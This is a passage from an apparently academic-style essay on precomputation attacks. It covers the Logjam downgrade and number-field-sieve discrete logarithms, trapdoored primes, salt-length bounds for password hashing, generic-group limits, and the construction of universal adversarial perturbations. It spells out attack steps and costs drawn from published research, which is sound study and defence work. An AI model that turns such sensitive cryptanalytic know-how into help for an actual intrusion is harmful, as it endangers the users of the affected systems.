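4. **Descent.** Only now does the attacker need the target, y. The attacker expresses y through moderately large primes, then expresses each of those through smaller ones, until all of them are in the database.

*A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (Fried, Gaudry and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical path through the descent for a 1024-bit prime. The path goes from a 135-bit prime through primes of 90, 65, 42 and 33 bits to a 31-bit prime, which is small enough for the database.

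Polynomial selection, sieving and linear algebra depend only on p. Like y, the base g isn't needed until the descent, because the database holds logarithms to an arbitrary base. The attacker finds the logarithms of g and y to that base and divides the second by the first. If a server changed its base but kept its prime, the attacker would need only one extra descent.

### One week for one prime

Adrian and colleagues carried out this computation in early 2015 for two 512-bit primes. For one of the primes, polynomial selection took 7,600 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), sieving took 21,400 and linear algebra took 60,000, about ten core-years in total.

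Sieving splits easily among machines and took 15 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 cores. Linear algebra is harder to split and took 120 hours on a cluster of 36 machines. The researchers deliberately sieved more than they had to. The extra equations let them choose a smaller system to solve, with 2.2 million rows and columns, and gave them a larger database, which shortened every later descent.

Once the database was ready, one server computed individual logarithms in 70 seconds on average, with a range of 34 to 206 seconds. By 2017 an improved version of the same software had reduced the linear algebra to 9,000 core-hours on the same hardware, and the whole precomputation to about two days.

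A week of computing on one prime is worthwhile only if many servers use that prime. In March 2015, the team scanned the public internet to find out which primes were widely used. They focused on "export-grade" Diffie-Hellman, which dates from the 1990s, when US rules limited exported products to primes of at most 512 bits. The rules no longer applied, but many servers still supported the short primes for compatibility. Among the million most popular web domains, 539,000 offered encrypted connections (HTTPS), and 8.4 percent of these, about 45,100 sites, accepted export-grade exchange.

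Two primes accounted for 92.3 percent of those sites. One, built into many versions of the Apache web server, accounted for 82 percent, or about 37,000 sites. The remaining 8 percent of sites used 463 other primes, with an average of fewer than eight sites per prime. An attacker could therefore reach nine sites in ten with two weeks of computing, but would need nearly nine years at the same rate to reach the rest.

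### The flaw that made the short primes usable

Up-to-date browsers never asked for export-grade exchange, so the precomputation alone did not threaten their users. The Logjam attack also exploits a mistake in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A TLS server signs its Diffie-Hellman values to prevent tampering in transit, but the signature does not cover the name of the method the server has chosen. An attacker who can intercept and change messages proceeds as follows.

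1. The browser sends a list of the methods it accepts, including ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker replaces the list with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime p, a base g and its own message gᵇ, all signed.
3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and forwards it. The signature is still valid.
4. The browser takes the short prime for the server's own choice and answers with gᵃ.
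5. The attacker uses the database to compute b from gᵇ, and from b the shared key.

Before exchanging data, each side normally sends a check value that it computes from the new key and all the messages it has sent and received. Those messages differ between the browser and the server, so the check would expose the attacker unless the attacker forges the server's value before the browser times out.

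Adrian and colleagues found several ways around the seventy-second delay, which is long for loading a web page. Command-line programs such as git wait much longer than browsers, or indefinitely. Firefox restarted its timer whenever it received a harmless warning message, so an attacker could keep the connection open by sending more of them. Some servers used the same b for many connections, so an attacker could compute it once and attack later connections immediately. Microsoft's TLS software, for example, kept b for two hours. Some browsers sent their first data before receiving the check value, so an attacker could record that data and decrypt it later.

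According to the scans, an attacker with precomputed databases for every 512-bit prime in use could have read typical browser connections to only 118 of the top million sites without tampering, because connections to the others would have used something stronger. Using the flaw to downgrade connections would have raised that number to 45,100. With the flaw but no precomputation, the attacker would have had a week of computing to do while the browser waited.

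### Shared primes and separate RSA keys

RSA, the other widely used public-key method of the time, also had an export-grade version, and earlier in 2015 researchers had published a similar downgrade attack on it called FREAK. An RSA public key contains a modulus, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can work out the private key. The number field sieve can also factor integers, but each key has its own modulus, and factoring one doesn't help factor the next.

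For a single target, RSA is easier to break than Diffie-Hellman. Adrian and colleagues put the sieving and linear algebra at 0.33 core-years for a 512-bit RSA modulus and 3.6 core-years for a 512-bit Diffie-Hellman prime. (Their own Diffie-Hellman run took about ten core-years because it used slower 2015 software.) But the Diffie-Hellman work is done only once per prime, and each logarithm afterwards takes about ten core-minutes. By the formula P/(C − T), attacking a shared prime takes less computation per target than RSA from the 11th target on. The table extends the comparison to longer keys, using the same researchers' figures.

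| Key length | Factor one RSA modulus | Precompute for one prime | Each logarithm afterwards | Shared prime cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 0.33 core-years | 3.6 core-years | 10 core-minutes | 11 targets |
| 768 bits | 900 core-years | 4,920 core-years | 43 core-hours | 6 targets |
| 1024 bits | about 1.1 million core-years | about 6.1 million core-years | 30 core-days | 6 targets |

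The break-even points are approximate because the figures come from different teams, programs and machines, and the bottom row is an extrapolation. With Adrian and colleagues' original 2015 figures, the break-even point for the 512-bit prime would be 13 targets. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*. They factored a 795-bit number and computed a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime on the same hardware, and found the logarithm not much harder, which supports a low break-even point.

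Factoring an RSA modulus lets an attacker decrypt every connection that relies on that key for its secrecy, whereas each new Diffie-Hellman exchange requires its own descent. An attacker interested in one busy server might therefore prefer to factor its RSA key, but a prime shared by many servers is the better target for attacking all of them.

In the table, the precomputation takes about 190,000 times as much work as one logarithm for 512-bit primes, about a million times as much for 768-bit primes, and some 70 million times as much for 1024-bit primes.

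### How hard is a 1024-bit prime?

In 2015 most web servers that used Diffie-Hellman had primes of 1024 bits or fewer. NIST had recommended at least 2048 bits since 2010, but many operators kept shorter primes to stay compatible with old software. Versions of Java released before 2014, for instance, could not handle primes longer than 1024 bits.

Nobody has published a discrete logarithm for an ordinary prime of that length. Boudot and colleagues' 795 bits is still the public record for primes without special structure. Estimates for 1024 bits therefore rest on a formula for the running time of the number field sieve,

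exp((1.923 + o(1)) × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3)).

According to the formula, a 1024-bit computation takes about 1,220 times as much work as a 768-bit one. A 768-bit computation from 2016 took 4,920 core-years, so a 1024-bit one would take roughly six million. This estimate is uncertain because the formula's o(1) term, which shrinks to zero for very large primes, may be significant at practical sizes. Adrian and colleagues warn that estimates made this way are often wrong by a factor of ten.

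The 2015 Logjam estimates turned out too high. They put a 768-bit prime at about 37,000 core-years, more than seven times what the computation took a year later. For a 1024-bit prime, the estimate fell from 45 million core-years in the 2015 slides to six million in the 2019 version. Most of the reduction came from linear algebra, where the earlier estimates had not allowed for better software and a better way of choosing the polynomials.

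An organization planning such a computation would probably build special chips. The 2019 estimate for hardware that could process one 1024-bit prime a year is about $13 million, compared with hundreds of millions in 2015. About $8 million of this is for sieving and is based on a published chip design. The remaining $5 million, for linear algebra, is much less certain. Doing that stage in a year on general-purpose supercomputers would cost just under $400 million, and the researchers divided this by 80 because others had estimated such a saving for factoring. They call this assumption optimistic.

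Precomputation for a single prime could have exposed many servers. One 1024-bit prime, called Oakley Group 2, had been part of internet standards since 1998. In 2015 it was the preferred choice of about 66 percent of servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry private traffic over public networks. It was also used in typical connections to 3.6 million servers for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. These were 26 percent of all SSH servers, and $13 million spread across them would come to less than $4 each. Precomputation for a different prime, the default in Apache, would have let an attacker read connections to 17.9 percent of the top million HTTPS sites. Computing databases for the ten most common primes would have raised this only to 24 percent, and would not have exposed any more VPN or SSH servers.

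The attacker would not need Logjam's downgrade or any other interference for any of these connections, because the servers chose the 1024-bit primes themselves. An eavesdropper could record the traffic and decrypt it at any later time. The computation needed for each target would still limit mass surveillance. At 30 core-days per logarithm, a million connections would take about 82,000 core-years on ordinary processors, although the sieving chips could probably speed this up.

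### Did the NSA do it?

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by *Der Spiegel* show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could decrypt VPN traffic on a large scale, but not how it did so. Adrian and colleagues proposed that the agency had done the precomputation for one or more 1024-bit primes.

Their main evidence is that the NSA needed the same things as an attacker computing discrete logarithms. Its analysts had to collect both sides of the key exchange and know the password-like "pre-shared key" that some VPNs use. They then sent the exchange to high-performance computers, which returned the decryption key. The pre-shared key would not be enough by itself, because the protocol combines it with the Diffie-Hellman secret. The process was also passive and appears to have worked on many different VPNs, regardless of who owned them, which would be hard to achieve by breaking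 into machines one at a time.

The US cryptologic program, which includes the NSA, also had the money. Its budget was $10.5 billion in 2012, and the next year's request gave priority to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". The budget doesn't show which method the agency pursued, though, and the agency could have paid for several.

Other explanations are possible. One leaked document mentions an "implant", malicious software in a router, that made VPN traffic readable. Adrian and colleagues reply that this implant worked without the key exchange messages, so it was probably separate from the technique that required them. But the agency could have had other implants, or known of a flaw in widely used VPN products that nobody outside has found. The computers also received a small amount of the encrypted traffic, which is not needed to compute a discrete logarithm but would help recover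 or check the final key.

The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is not conclusive. The documents fit a discrete-logarithm attack well, and the cost estimates suggest the NSA could afford one, but neither shows that the agency carried one out.

### Longer primes instead of private ones

Adrian and colleagues reported that after Logjam became public, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Firefox began to reject primes shorter than 1024 bits, and Safari those shorter than 768. Chrome later dropped finite-field Diffie-Hellman. The draft of TLS 1.3 added a signal to expose downgrades.

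This left the shared primes. Each server could generate its own prime, the equivalent of a salt, and a modern computer does this easily. But Adrian and colleagues recommended it only as a last resort, for operators who could use neither elliptic curves nor a prime of at least 2048 bits.

A private prime stops an attacker from reusing one precomputation against many servers, but it does not make any one server harder to break. A private 1024-bit prime would not stop a government willing and able to devote six million core-years to reading one server's traffic. A longer prime makes even the first target harder to break. By the formula above, a 2048-bit prime takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. With that much work required, it matters little how many servers share the prime, unless someone finds a much better algorithm.

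Private primes also create a problem for clients such as browsers, which have no efficient way to check whether an unfamiliar p and g are safe (Gillmor, 2016, *Negotiated Finite Field Diffie-Hellman Ephemeral Parameters for Transport Layer Security (TLS)*). A client would have to test that p is prime and factor p − 1, because if p − 1 has many small factors, an attacker may be able to learn the secret exponent piece by piece. A client can check a known prime by comparing it with a list.

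Gillmor's RFC 7919 therefore defines five shared primes for TLS, ranging from 2048 to 8192 bits. All are "safe" primes, meaning that (p − 1)/2 is also prime, so p − 1 has no small factors other than 2. The browser sends the server a list of the primes it accepts, so the server no longer risks choosing one too long for the browser to handle.

RFC 7919 acknowledges that sharing primes carries risk. Gillmor chose not to reuse the existing primes for VPNs, partly because using the same primes in several protocols "increases the value for an attacker" who can break one. The RFC rates the 2048-bit prime at 103 bits of security and the 3072-bit prime at 125. A rating of 103 bits means that breaking the prime should take about as much work as trying 2¹⁰³ keys. The RFC recommends the stronger primes for users who need confidentiality for a very long time.

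### Primes with a hidden weakness

If everyone uses the same few primes, whoever chooses them has to be trustworthy. Fried and colleagues showed how much harm a dishonest designer could do. The number field sieve runs much faster when the two polynomials it uses have unusually small coefficients. For almost all primes no such pair exists, but a designer can start from the polynomials, derive the prime from them, and publish only the prime.

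The researchers built a 1024-bit prime this way and attacked it as its designer would. The precomputation took about 400 core-years, spread over two months on academic computers, and each logarithm then took 80 minutes on several hundred cores. Precomputation for an ordinary prime of the same length would take an estimated six million core-years, about 15,000 times as much. The difference came from the secret polynomials and, in part, from the prime's form, which suited digital signatures and made the linear algebra several times faster than for a safe prime.

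The prime looks random to everyone but its designer. An outsider who suspected a trapdoor could try possible polynomials one by one, but the designer chose from about 2⁸⁰ of them, so the search would be at least as hard as attacking the prime by other means. When cryptographers debated such trapdoors at a conference in 1992, most of the panel thought they would be difficult to hide. They were discussing 512-bit primes, which leave a designer much less room to hide one. Fried and colleagues argue that dismissing the risk was a mistake.

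The researchers searched about two million primes from encryption keys, web servers and SSH servers and found no hidden trapdoors. Their method could detect only badly hidden polynomials, so this result is weak evidence against trapdoors planted by competent designers. The search did find some visibly weak primes. In March 2015, 150 web servers used 2⁵¹² − 38,117, for which the researchers completed the whole precomputation in about three and a half hours on 1,288 cores. Eighteen months later, 134 servers were still using it.

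The defence is to derive a shared prime from something its designer could not have chosen. Gillmor's primes take most of their digits from e, the base of natural logarithms, and the Oakley primes take most of theirs from π. A designer can also generate a prime from a random starting value (a seed) and publish the seed so others can repeat the process. The US signature standard recommended this but did not require it, and few designers did it. The internet standard RFC 5114 lists primes without seeds, and in 2016 more than 900,000 web servers and 340,000 VPN servers chose or supported them.

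Longer primes also help against trapdoors, but only partly. Fried and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2048-bit prime with hidden polynomials would take its designer 6.4 billion core-years, which is probably out of reach but far below the security that users expect from 2048 bits. Private primes do not solve the problem either. Dorey, Chang-Fong and Essex (2017), in *Indiscreet Logs*, examined trapdoored moduli in TLS, where software typically treats the values it receives as sound. A browser that accepts any custom modulus relies on every server operator, and whoever wrote the operator's software, instead of a few public standards.

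### Elliptic curves and the current position

Adrian and colleagues' first recommendation was to switch from Diffie-Hellman with prime numbers to Diffie-Hellman with elliptic curves. The exchange works in much the same way, but with points on a curve in place of remainders modulo p. There is no known equivalent of factoring a point into small primes, so index calculus does not work on the curves in common use. Attackers must use general methods, which gain much less from precomputation, so it is safer for millions of servers to share a curve than to share a prime. Elliptic-curve keys are also shorter and faster to use.

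In December 2026 this advice became less certain. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect Diffie-Hellman with primes, with elliptic curves, or both. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

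Others have drawn conclusions from the NSA's advisory of December 2, which urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects that the common 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than believed, because the advisory still allows a larger curve and RSA for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curve and long RSA keys.

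Even without the new findings, both forms of Diffie-Hellman were due for replacement, because a large enough quantum computer could compute the logarithms quickly. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. A server that adopts a longer prime or a new algorithm protects only its later connections, and anyone who recorded the earlier ones can still attack them.

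## What precomputation can gain, and what salt takes away

Someone may yet find better methods than rainbow tables and the Logjam computation, so cryptographers have tried to prove limits on how much any stored result can help an attacker, however long the attacker spent preparing it. These limits also show how long a salt needs to be.

### Advice about a known function

In *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, Dodis, Guo and Katz (2017) divide an attack into two stages. Before any target appears, the attacker studies the hash function H, with no limit on computing time, and writes down S bits of notes, known as advice. When a target arrives, the attacker can use the advice and evaluate H up to T times. The advice might be a rainbow table, or something nobody has thought of yet. (For Hellman's tables, S counted stored pairs. The formulas here count bits, but they ignore constant and logarithmic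 factors, so the difference matters little.)

Dodis and colleagues treat H as a random function, meaning that each output is chosen independently at random. The attacker can therefore learn about H only from the advice and from evaluating it. A real hash function may have flaws that a random function lacks, so these limits describe the best security that a well-designed one can offer.

Each target also comes with one of K equally likely salts, which the attacker sees only after writing the advice. With no salt, K is 1. If the password is equally likely to be any of N candidates, the attacker's chance of finding it is at most about

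ST/(KN) + T/N.

The term T/N is the chance of success by plain search, with T guesses among N candidates. The advice can add at most ST/(KN). This amount grows with S and T because an attacker can cover more passwords with a larger table or more time to use it. It shrinks as K grows because each salt in effect creates a new function with N inputs, and the same S bits have to cover all K functions.

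The proof uses a successful attacker to compress data. The complete list of a random function's KN outputs cannot be compressed. But suppose an attacker can find the input for a fraction ε of these outputs. Someone storing the list could then leave out which inputs produce certain outputs, and run the attacker later to fill them in. The attacker may query an output that is missing from the list. Dodis and colleagues avoid most such clashes by considering only a random one in 10T of the entries for omission. This still saves about εKN/T bits, but running the attacker requires storing its S bits of advice. If the saving were larger than S, the list would have been compressed, so εKN/T can be at most about S, which gives ε ≤ ST/(KN).

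### How much salt is enough

If N = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion possible passwords, and S and T are both 2²⁷, the attacker can store about 17 MB and evaluate H 134 million times per target. Plain search succeeds with probability 2²⁷/2⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹³, or 1 in 8,192.

Without salt, the advice term is 2⁵⁴/2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁴. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula sets no limit. Hellman's method works at about this size, since S²T = N² holds when S and T are both 2^26.7.

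With a 32-bit salt, K = 2³² and the advice term falls to 2⁵⁴/2⁷² = 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 262,144. The advice can now increase the attacker's chance of success from plain search by at most about 1/32 of that chance, because the attacker has only 2²⁷ bits of advice to cover 2³² salts, or one bit for every 32 salts.

Dividing the advice term by T/N leaves S/K, so advice helps little once there are more salts than bits of storage. The 12-bit salt of early Unix had 4,096 values, which in this example leaves an advice term of 4 and again guarantees nothing. NIST's minimum of 32 bits is enough against an attacker who can store half a gigabyte. Mandiant's 8.8 TB of tables amount to about 2⁴⁶ bits, so against them the salt needs at least 46 bits. The 128 bits that RFC 9106 recommends allow more salts than any conceivable attacker could store bits. Dodis and colleagues give a simpler rule, that the salt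 should be as long as the secret. The limit then returns to about T/N, as if the attacker had no advice, provided that S ≤ T ≤ N.

These figures omit a factor of log N (40 here) in the search term of the proved limit, and constants that Dodis and colleagues did not try to make small. The formula assumes that the salt is random, so it does not apply where an attacker can choose the value, as with the Net-NTLMv1 challenge. T/N does not depend on K, so a salt of any length leaves the search for a single password as easy as before, which is why systems also need slow hash functions.

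### The gap between the limit and known attacks

The best attacks known fall short of the limit. The natural way to adapt rainbow tables to salt is to divide the storage among K sets of tables, one for each salt. In Dodis and colleagues' formula for this attack, the advice term is the cube root of S²T/(K²N²) whenever that is smaller than ST/(KN). With the 32-bit salt above, it comes to 2⁻²¹, an eighth of the limit.

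Without salt, there is also a gap between the proved limit and Hellman's method. If S and T are equal, the limit allows an attack with both at √N, or about a million when N = 2⁴⁰, while Hellman's method needs about a hundred times as much of each. Nobody knows whether a better attack exists. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (2026) cites a result by Barkan, Biham and Shamir that no method of the same general type as Hellman's can do much better, though a different type might.

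Proving a stronger limit appears to be very hard. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) reports that proving much better limits would settle a question about Boolean circuits that has been open for about 50 years, even if those limits applied only to attackers who cannot base one evaluation on the result of another.

Hellman's analysis also assumes that H behaves like a random function. Fiat and Naor removed this assumption in 1991 with a method that works for every function but needs more storage and time. In the worst case S³T = N³, so S and T can both be N^(3/4), or 2³⁰ in the example. *Function Inversion Reporting* (2026) gives a version with S²T = N³q, where q is the probability that two random inputs have the same output. For a random function q is about 2/N, so S²T is about 2N², twice Hellman's value. Designers therefore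 cannot prevent precomputation by making H irregular. They need salt, or so many possible passwords that even N^(2/3) storage and time is infeasible.

### Discrete logarithms without structure

Advice can help more with discrete logarithms. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2017), in *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, studied generic algorithms, which can multiply elements of a group together but make no use of how the elements are written. A generic algorithm therefore works on elliptic-curve points as well as on remainders modulo a prime. If the group has N elements, where N is prime, and the attack succeeds with probability ε, then up to logarithmic factors

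ST² ≥ εN.

An attack that usually succeeds can have both S and T as low as N^(1/3), compared with N^(2/3) for Hellman's tables. Without advice, a generic attack needs about √N steps.

An earlier attack meets this limit. The attacker defines a walk through the group in which each step multiplies the current element by a power of g determined by a hash of that element. In preparation, the attacker takes N^(1/3) walks of N^(1/3) steps each, starting from known powers of g, and stores each endpoint with its logarithm. When a message y arrives, the attacker walks from y until reaching a stored endpoint. If the steps added 900 to the exponent and the endpoint's logarithm is 5,000, then the logarithm of y is 5,000 − 900 = 4,100.

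The stored walks pass through about N^(2/3) elements, a small fraction of the group, so y is probably not among them. But the walk from y has N^(1/3) chances to land on one of these elements, so it is likely to do so. It then follows the stored walk to its endpoint. The attacker knows how much every step added and can subtract to find the discrete logarithm of y. In a password table, this kind of merge produces a false alarm, because the attacker cannot work backwards from the meeting point to the password.

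Earlier versions of the attack assumed a random hash function that took no space to store. In *A Fully-Constructive Discrete-Logarithm Preprocessing Algorithm with an Optimal Time-Space Tradeoff*, Rotem and Segev (2022) replaced it with explicit functions, counted the space and time needed to store and compute them, and still matched the limit.

### The price of the preparation

The inequality ST² ≥ εN places no limit on the time spent on preparation. In a 2018 talk, Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan presented a further result that does. If P is the number of steps in the precomputation, then

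PT + T² ≥ εN,

up to a constant factor. An attack with T = N^(1/3) therefore needs a P of about N^(2/3), which is more than the √N steps it takes to compute a logarithm from scratch.

P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, has about 2²⁵⁶ points. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) estimated that an attacker with the right precomputed advice could compute a logarithm on it in about 2⁸⁶ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the ordinary attack. But the precomputation would take about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, so by the formula P/(C − T), it would save work only after 2⁴², or more than four trillion, logarithms.

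The attacker would also need to store about 2⁸⁵ points. With only as much storage as Mandiant's tables, 2⁴⁶ bits, the inequalities require T to be at least about 2¹⁰⁵ and P at least about 2¹⁵¹, both far too many steps to carry out. Compared with computing one logarithm from scratch, each logarithm would take about eight million times fewer steps, but the preparation would take about eight million times more.

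Bernstein and Lange use such cases to criticize how cryptographers define security. Under a standard definition, a system is secure if no fast attack exists, and only the time to run the attack counts, not the time to find it. In their most extreme example, there is presumably some 192-bit string that would give an attacker a slight edge in telling the output of AES, the standard cipher, with a 128-bit key from random data. Finding that string by the best known method would require trying about 2¹⁸⁹ strings and computing 2¹²⁸ hashes for each. This already counts as an attack under the standard definition, though nobody will ever carry it out.

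They recommend counting the hardware too, by multiplying the chip area an attack uses by its running time. A huge table takes up area that could hold processors instead, and by this measure precomputation gives no advantage on P-256. Amirazizi and Hellman made a similar point about password tables in 1988.

*Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless allows the attacker unlimited preparation. The paper acknowledges that this may include unrealistic attackers, but a determined attacker may know the system in advance and reuse one large computation against many targets. A limit that holds for unlimited preparation also holds for any realistic amount, but an attack that needs unlimited preparation may be impractical, so P has to be checked in each case.

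### Why the number field sieve does better

Logjam would be infeasible if the limit for generic algorithms applied to it. *NSA in P/poly* (Aaronson, 2015) gives the size of the database for a 512-bit prime as 2.5 GB, or about 2³⁴ bits. With that much advice and a group of about 2⁵¹² elements, a generic algorithm would need some 2²³⁹ steps per logarithm. Logjam takes about ten core-minutes, or roughly 2⁴¹ processor cycles.

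The number field sieve is not generic, because it treats remainders modulo p as whole numbers and factors them. In the example with p = 107, the attacker used 9 = 3 × 3. A generic algorithm receives each element only as an arbitrary label. It can obtain the label for the product of two elements, but it cannot tell that a label stands for 9, so it cannot use the factors of 9. The limit therefore shows only that any faster attack must use some feature of the particular group.

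In 2026, Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu, in *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, extended the limits to attackers who can use some of this structure. Suppose that a fraction δ of the elements have useful factorizations, and that the attacker can multiply and factor these for free. In a group of q elements, where q is prime, the chance of success is then at most about

ST²/q + δT.

The first term is the limit for generic algorithms, and the second is the chance of reaching an element with useful structure within T steps. In the example with p = 107, 47 of the 106 possible remainders factor completely into 2, 3, 5 and 7, so an attacker who tries random remainders needs a little over two attempts on average. For large primes δ is tiny, but with a suitable list of small primes it is far larger than 1/√q, and index calculus is faster than every generic method.

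Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues showed that a basic form of index calculus is close to optimal among algorithms that use only this kind of structure. They have not yet extended the model to the number field sieve, which factors numbers in two different ways at once, so there is no comparable proven limit on what Logjam's method, or a better one, could gain.

Choosing among several primes can work somewhat like a salt. Aaronson suggested that programs could pick at random from a library of millions of primes. With a million primes, an attacker who had done the precomputation for ten could read only one connection in 100,000. After a reader, Greg Maxwell, objected, Aaronson agreed that the library would be a stopgap at best and that longer primes are the better defence.

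### Tables, databases and finished answers

A rainbow table produces a different answer for each target. It has to store some information about every password it covers, so its coverage depends on its size, and the attacker has to recompute whatever it doesn't store. A database of logarithms speeds up a solver and contains none of the exponents the attacker is looking for. The solver still has to do some work on every message, but it can handle any message that uses the prime.

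Sometimes a single precomputed answer works every time. One example is a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Digital signatures normally cover only a document's hash, so someone with a harmless document and a harmful one that collide could get the first signed and attach the signature to the second. If H has M possible outputs, finding a collision takes about √M evaluations, or 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit hash. Storing the collision takes only as much space as the two inputs, and reusing it takes no further evaluations of H.

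Without salt, no fixed hash function is safe against an attacker with a stored collision, however long its output. With K possible salts, an attacker needs a collision for the particular salt in use. Dodis and colleagues showed that the chance of producing one is at most about

S/K + T²/M.

The term T²/M is the chance of finding a new collision after the salt is known. The term S/K is the chance that the attacker already has one, since S bits can hold collisions for roughly S salts, ignoring the length of each entry. The simplest attack matches this limit: the attacker stores as many collisions as possible, uses one if it fits the salt, and otherwise searches for a new one.

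T does not appear in S/K, because a finished answer needs no further computation. With a 32-bit salt and S = 2²⁷, the stored collisions succeed up to one time in 32. In the password example, the same salt and the same amount of advice added at most one chance in 262,144. Defending against finished answers therefore requires a longer salt. However, preparing collisions for 2²⁷ salts of a 128-bit hash would take 2⁹¹ evaluations, at 2⁶⁴ per collision.

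The limit also assumes that the whole salted hash behaves like a random function. Many hash functions instead follow the Merkle–Damgård design, which processes a message in blocks and updates an internal value after each one. Coretti and colleagues showed that for such an m-bit hash, advice reduces the work of finding a collision from about 2^(m/2) to about 2^(m/3), even with salt. The attacker can store collisions that start from certain internal values and, once the salt is known, add blocks until the computation reaches one of those values. For a 128-bit hash, this takes about 2⁴³ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, not counting the preparation.

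### Many targets at once

An attacker who already holds many targets can also save work by batching, without any precomputation. For example, a thief can hash each guess once and check it against a whole file of unsalted hashes. If the file contains n hashes and there are N candidates, a full search takes N hash evaluations, or N/n per hash in the file.

For large files, this can take less work than using a table that somebody else has already computed. A lookup in Oechslin's LanManager tables took 11.8 million evaluations on average, while a search through every candidate takes about 80 billion. The search therefore needs fewer evaluations once the file has more than about 7,000 hashes. In general, Hellman's method takes N^(2/3) steps per lookup, so batching takes fewer steps above about N^(1/3) hashes, or some 10,000 when N = 2⁴⁰.

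Salt stops batching too. Without salt, batching and precomputation suit different situations. Batching needs almost no storage beyond the file of hashes, but the attacker must already have the targets and may wait a long time for the first result. If another hash arrives after the search, the attacker has to repeat the search. An attacker with precomputed results can break a single target soon after it appears, as Logjam required.

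With discrete logarithms, work on one target can help with the next. An attacker can keep the endpoints of the walks made for one logarithm and reuse them for later ones. Bernstein and Lange cite results showing that this reduces the work per logarithm by a factor of √U for U targets. On P-256, a precomputation of 2¹⁷⁰ steps starts to save work over separate attacks at 2⁴² keys. An attacker who already had all those keys would do better to attack them as a batch, which would take about 2¹⁰⁷ steps per logarithm. The total would be about 2¹⁴⁹ steps, a two-millionth of the precomputation.

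A low average amount of computation over many targets is therefore not enough to show that an attacker used precomputation. The attacker must also be able to use the result on targets that were unknown to them when they did the computation.

### Four conditions for cheap reuse

Reusing a precomputed attack takes little work when four conditions hold, and we can check them for a machine-learning model as well as for a hash function or a prime.

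1. **The targets share a parameter that the attacker knows in advance.** Unsalted LanManager hashes all depend on the same function, and most sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman used one of two primes. Random salts and private primes remove the shared parameter.
2. **The costly step depends only on that parameter.** The number field sieve meets this condition for a shared prime. It does not for RSA, where each key has its own modulus to factor.
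3. **The result works on each new target at little extra cost.** A stored collision costs nothing more to use, and a logarithm modulo a precomputed 512-bit prime costs little. Rainbow tables for a deliberately slow hash fail this condition even without salt. Low coverage also raises the cost per success.
4. **The parameter stays fixed long enough.** The attacker has to finish the precomputation and then meet enough targets to repay it. An attacker could have spent years on Oakley Group 2 and still found millions of servers using it.

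How long a parameter must stay fixed for the attack to work depends on whether the attacker has to act while the target still uses it. Logjam's downgrade works only during a connection, so the attacker needs the precomputed database before the server changes its prime. With recorded traffic or stolen password hashes, the attacker can start the computation even after the parameter has changed.

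## Universal adversarial perturbations

A universal perturbation, like a stored hash collision, can be reused without further computation. The attacker computes it once for a network, stores it in the space of one image, and adds it to any later picture. Unlike a stored collision, which always works, the perturbation works on only some pictures.

### What counts as universal

*Universal adversarial perturbations* gives a definition with two limits. Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x. A perturbation v is universal if

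‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and k(x + v) ≠ k(x) with probability at least 1 − δ

for an image x drawn at random from the natural images the classifier might meet. Here ξ limits the size of the perturbation, and δ is the largest share of images it may fail to fool. As Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, point out, no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from the rest, so a claim of universality means little without the success rate.

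The size ‖v‖ can be measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The 2016 experiments limited the maximum norm to 10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, or the Euclidean norm to 2,000. Each limit is about 4 percent of the corresponding norm of an average image, and the change is barely visible.

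The fooling rate is the share of images for which the perturbation changes the network's label. This includes images that the network had mislabelled and the perturbation happened to correct.

### Building one perturbation from many images

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set of sample images, and goes through them in order.

1. If v already changes the label of the current image, the algorithm moves on to the next one.
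2. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that would do so and adds it to v.
3. If v is now too large, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. Under the maximum norm, this means cutting any change of more than 10 back to 10.
4. After the last image, it measures the fooling rate on the whole set. If the rate is below 1 − δ, it goes through the set again.

Finding the smallest extra change exactly is hard for a neural network, so the researchers used DeepFool, a fast approximate method.

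As a toy example, suppose that images have only two pixel values, and that neither may change by more than 10. The classifier changes its label

- for image 1, if the first value falls by at least 3;
- for image 2, if the first value rises by at least 6;
- for image 3, if the second value rises by at least 8;
- for image 4, if the two changes add up to at least 18.

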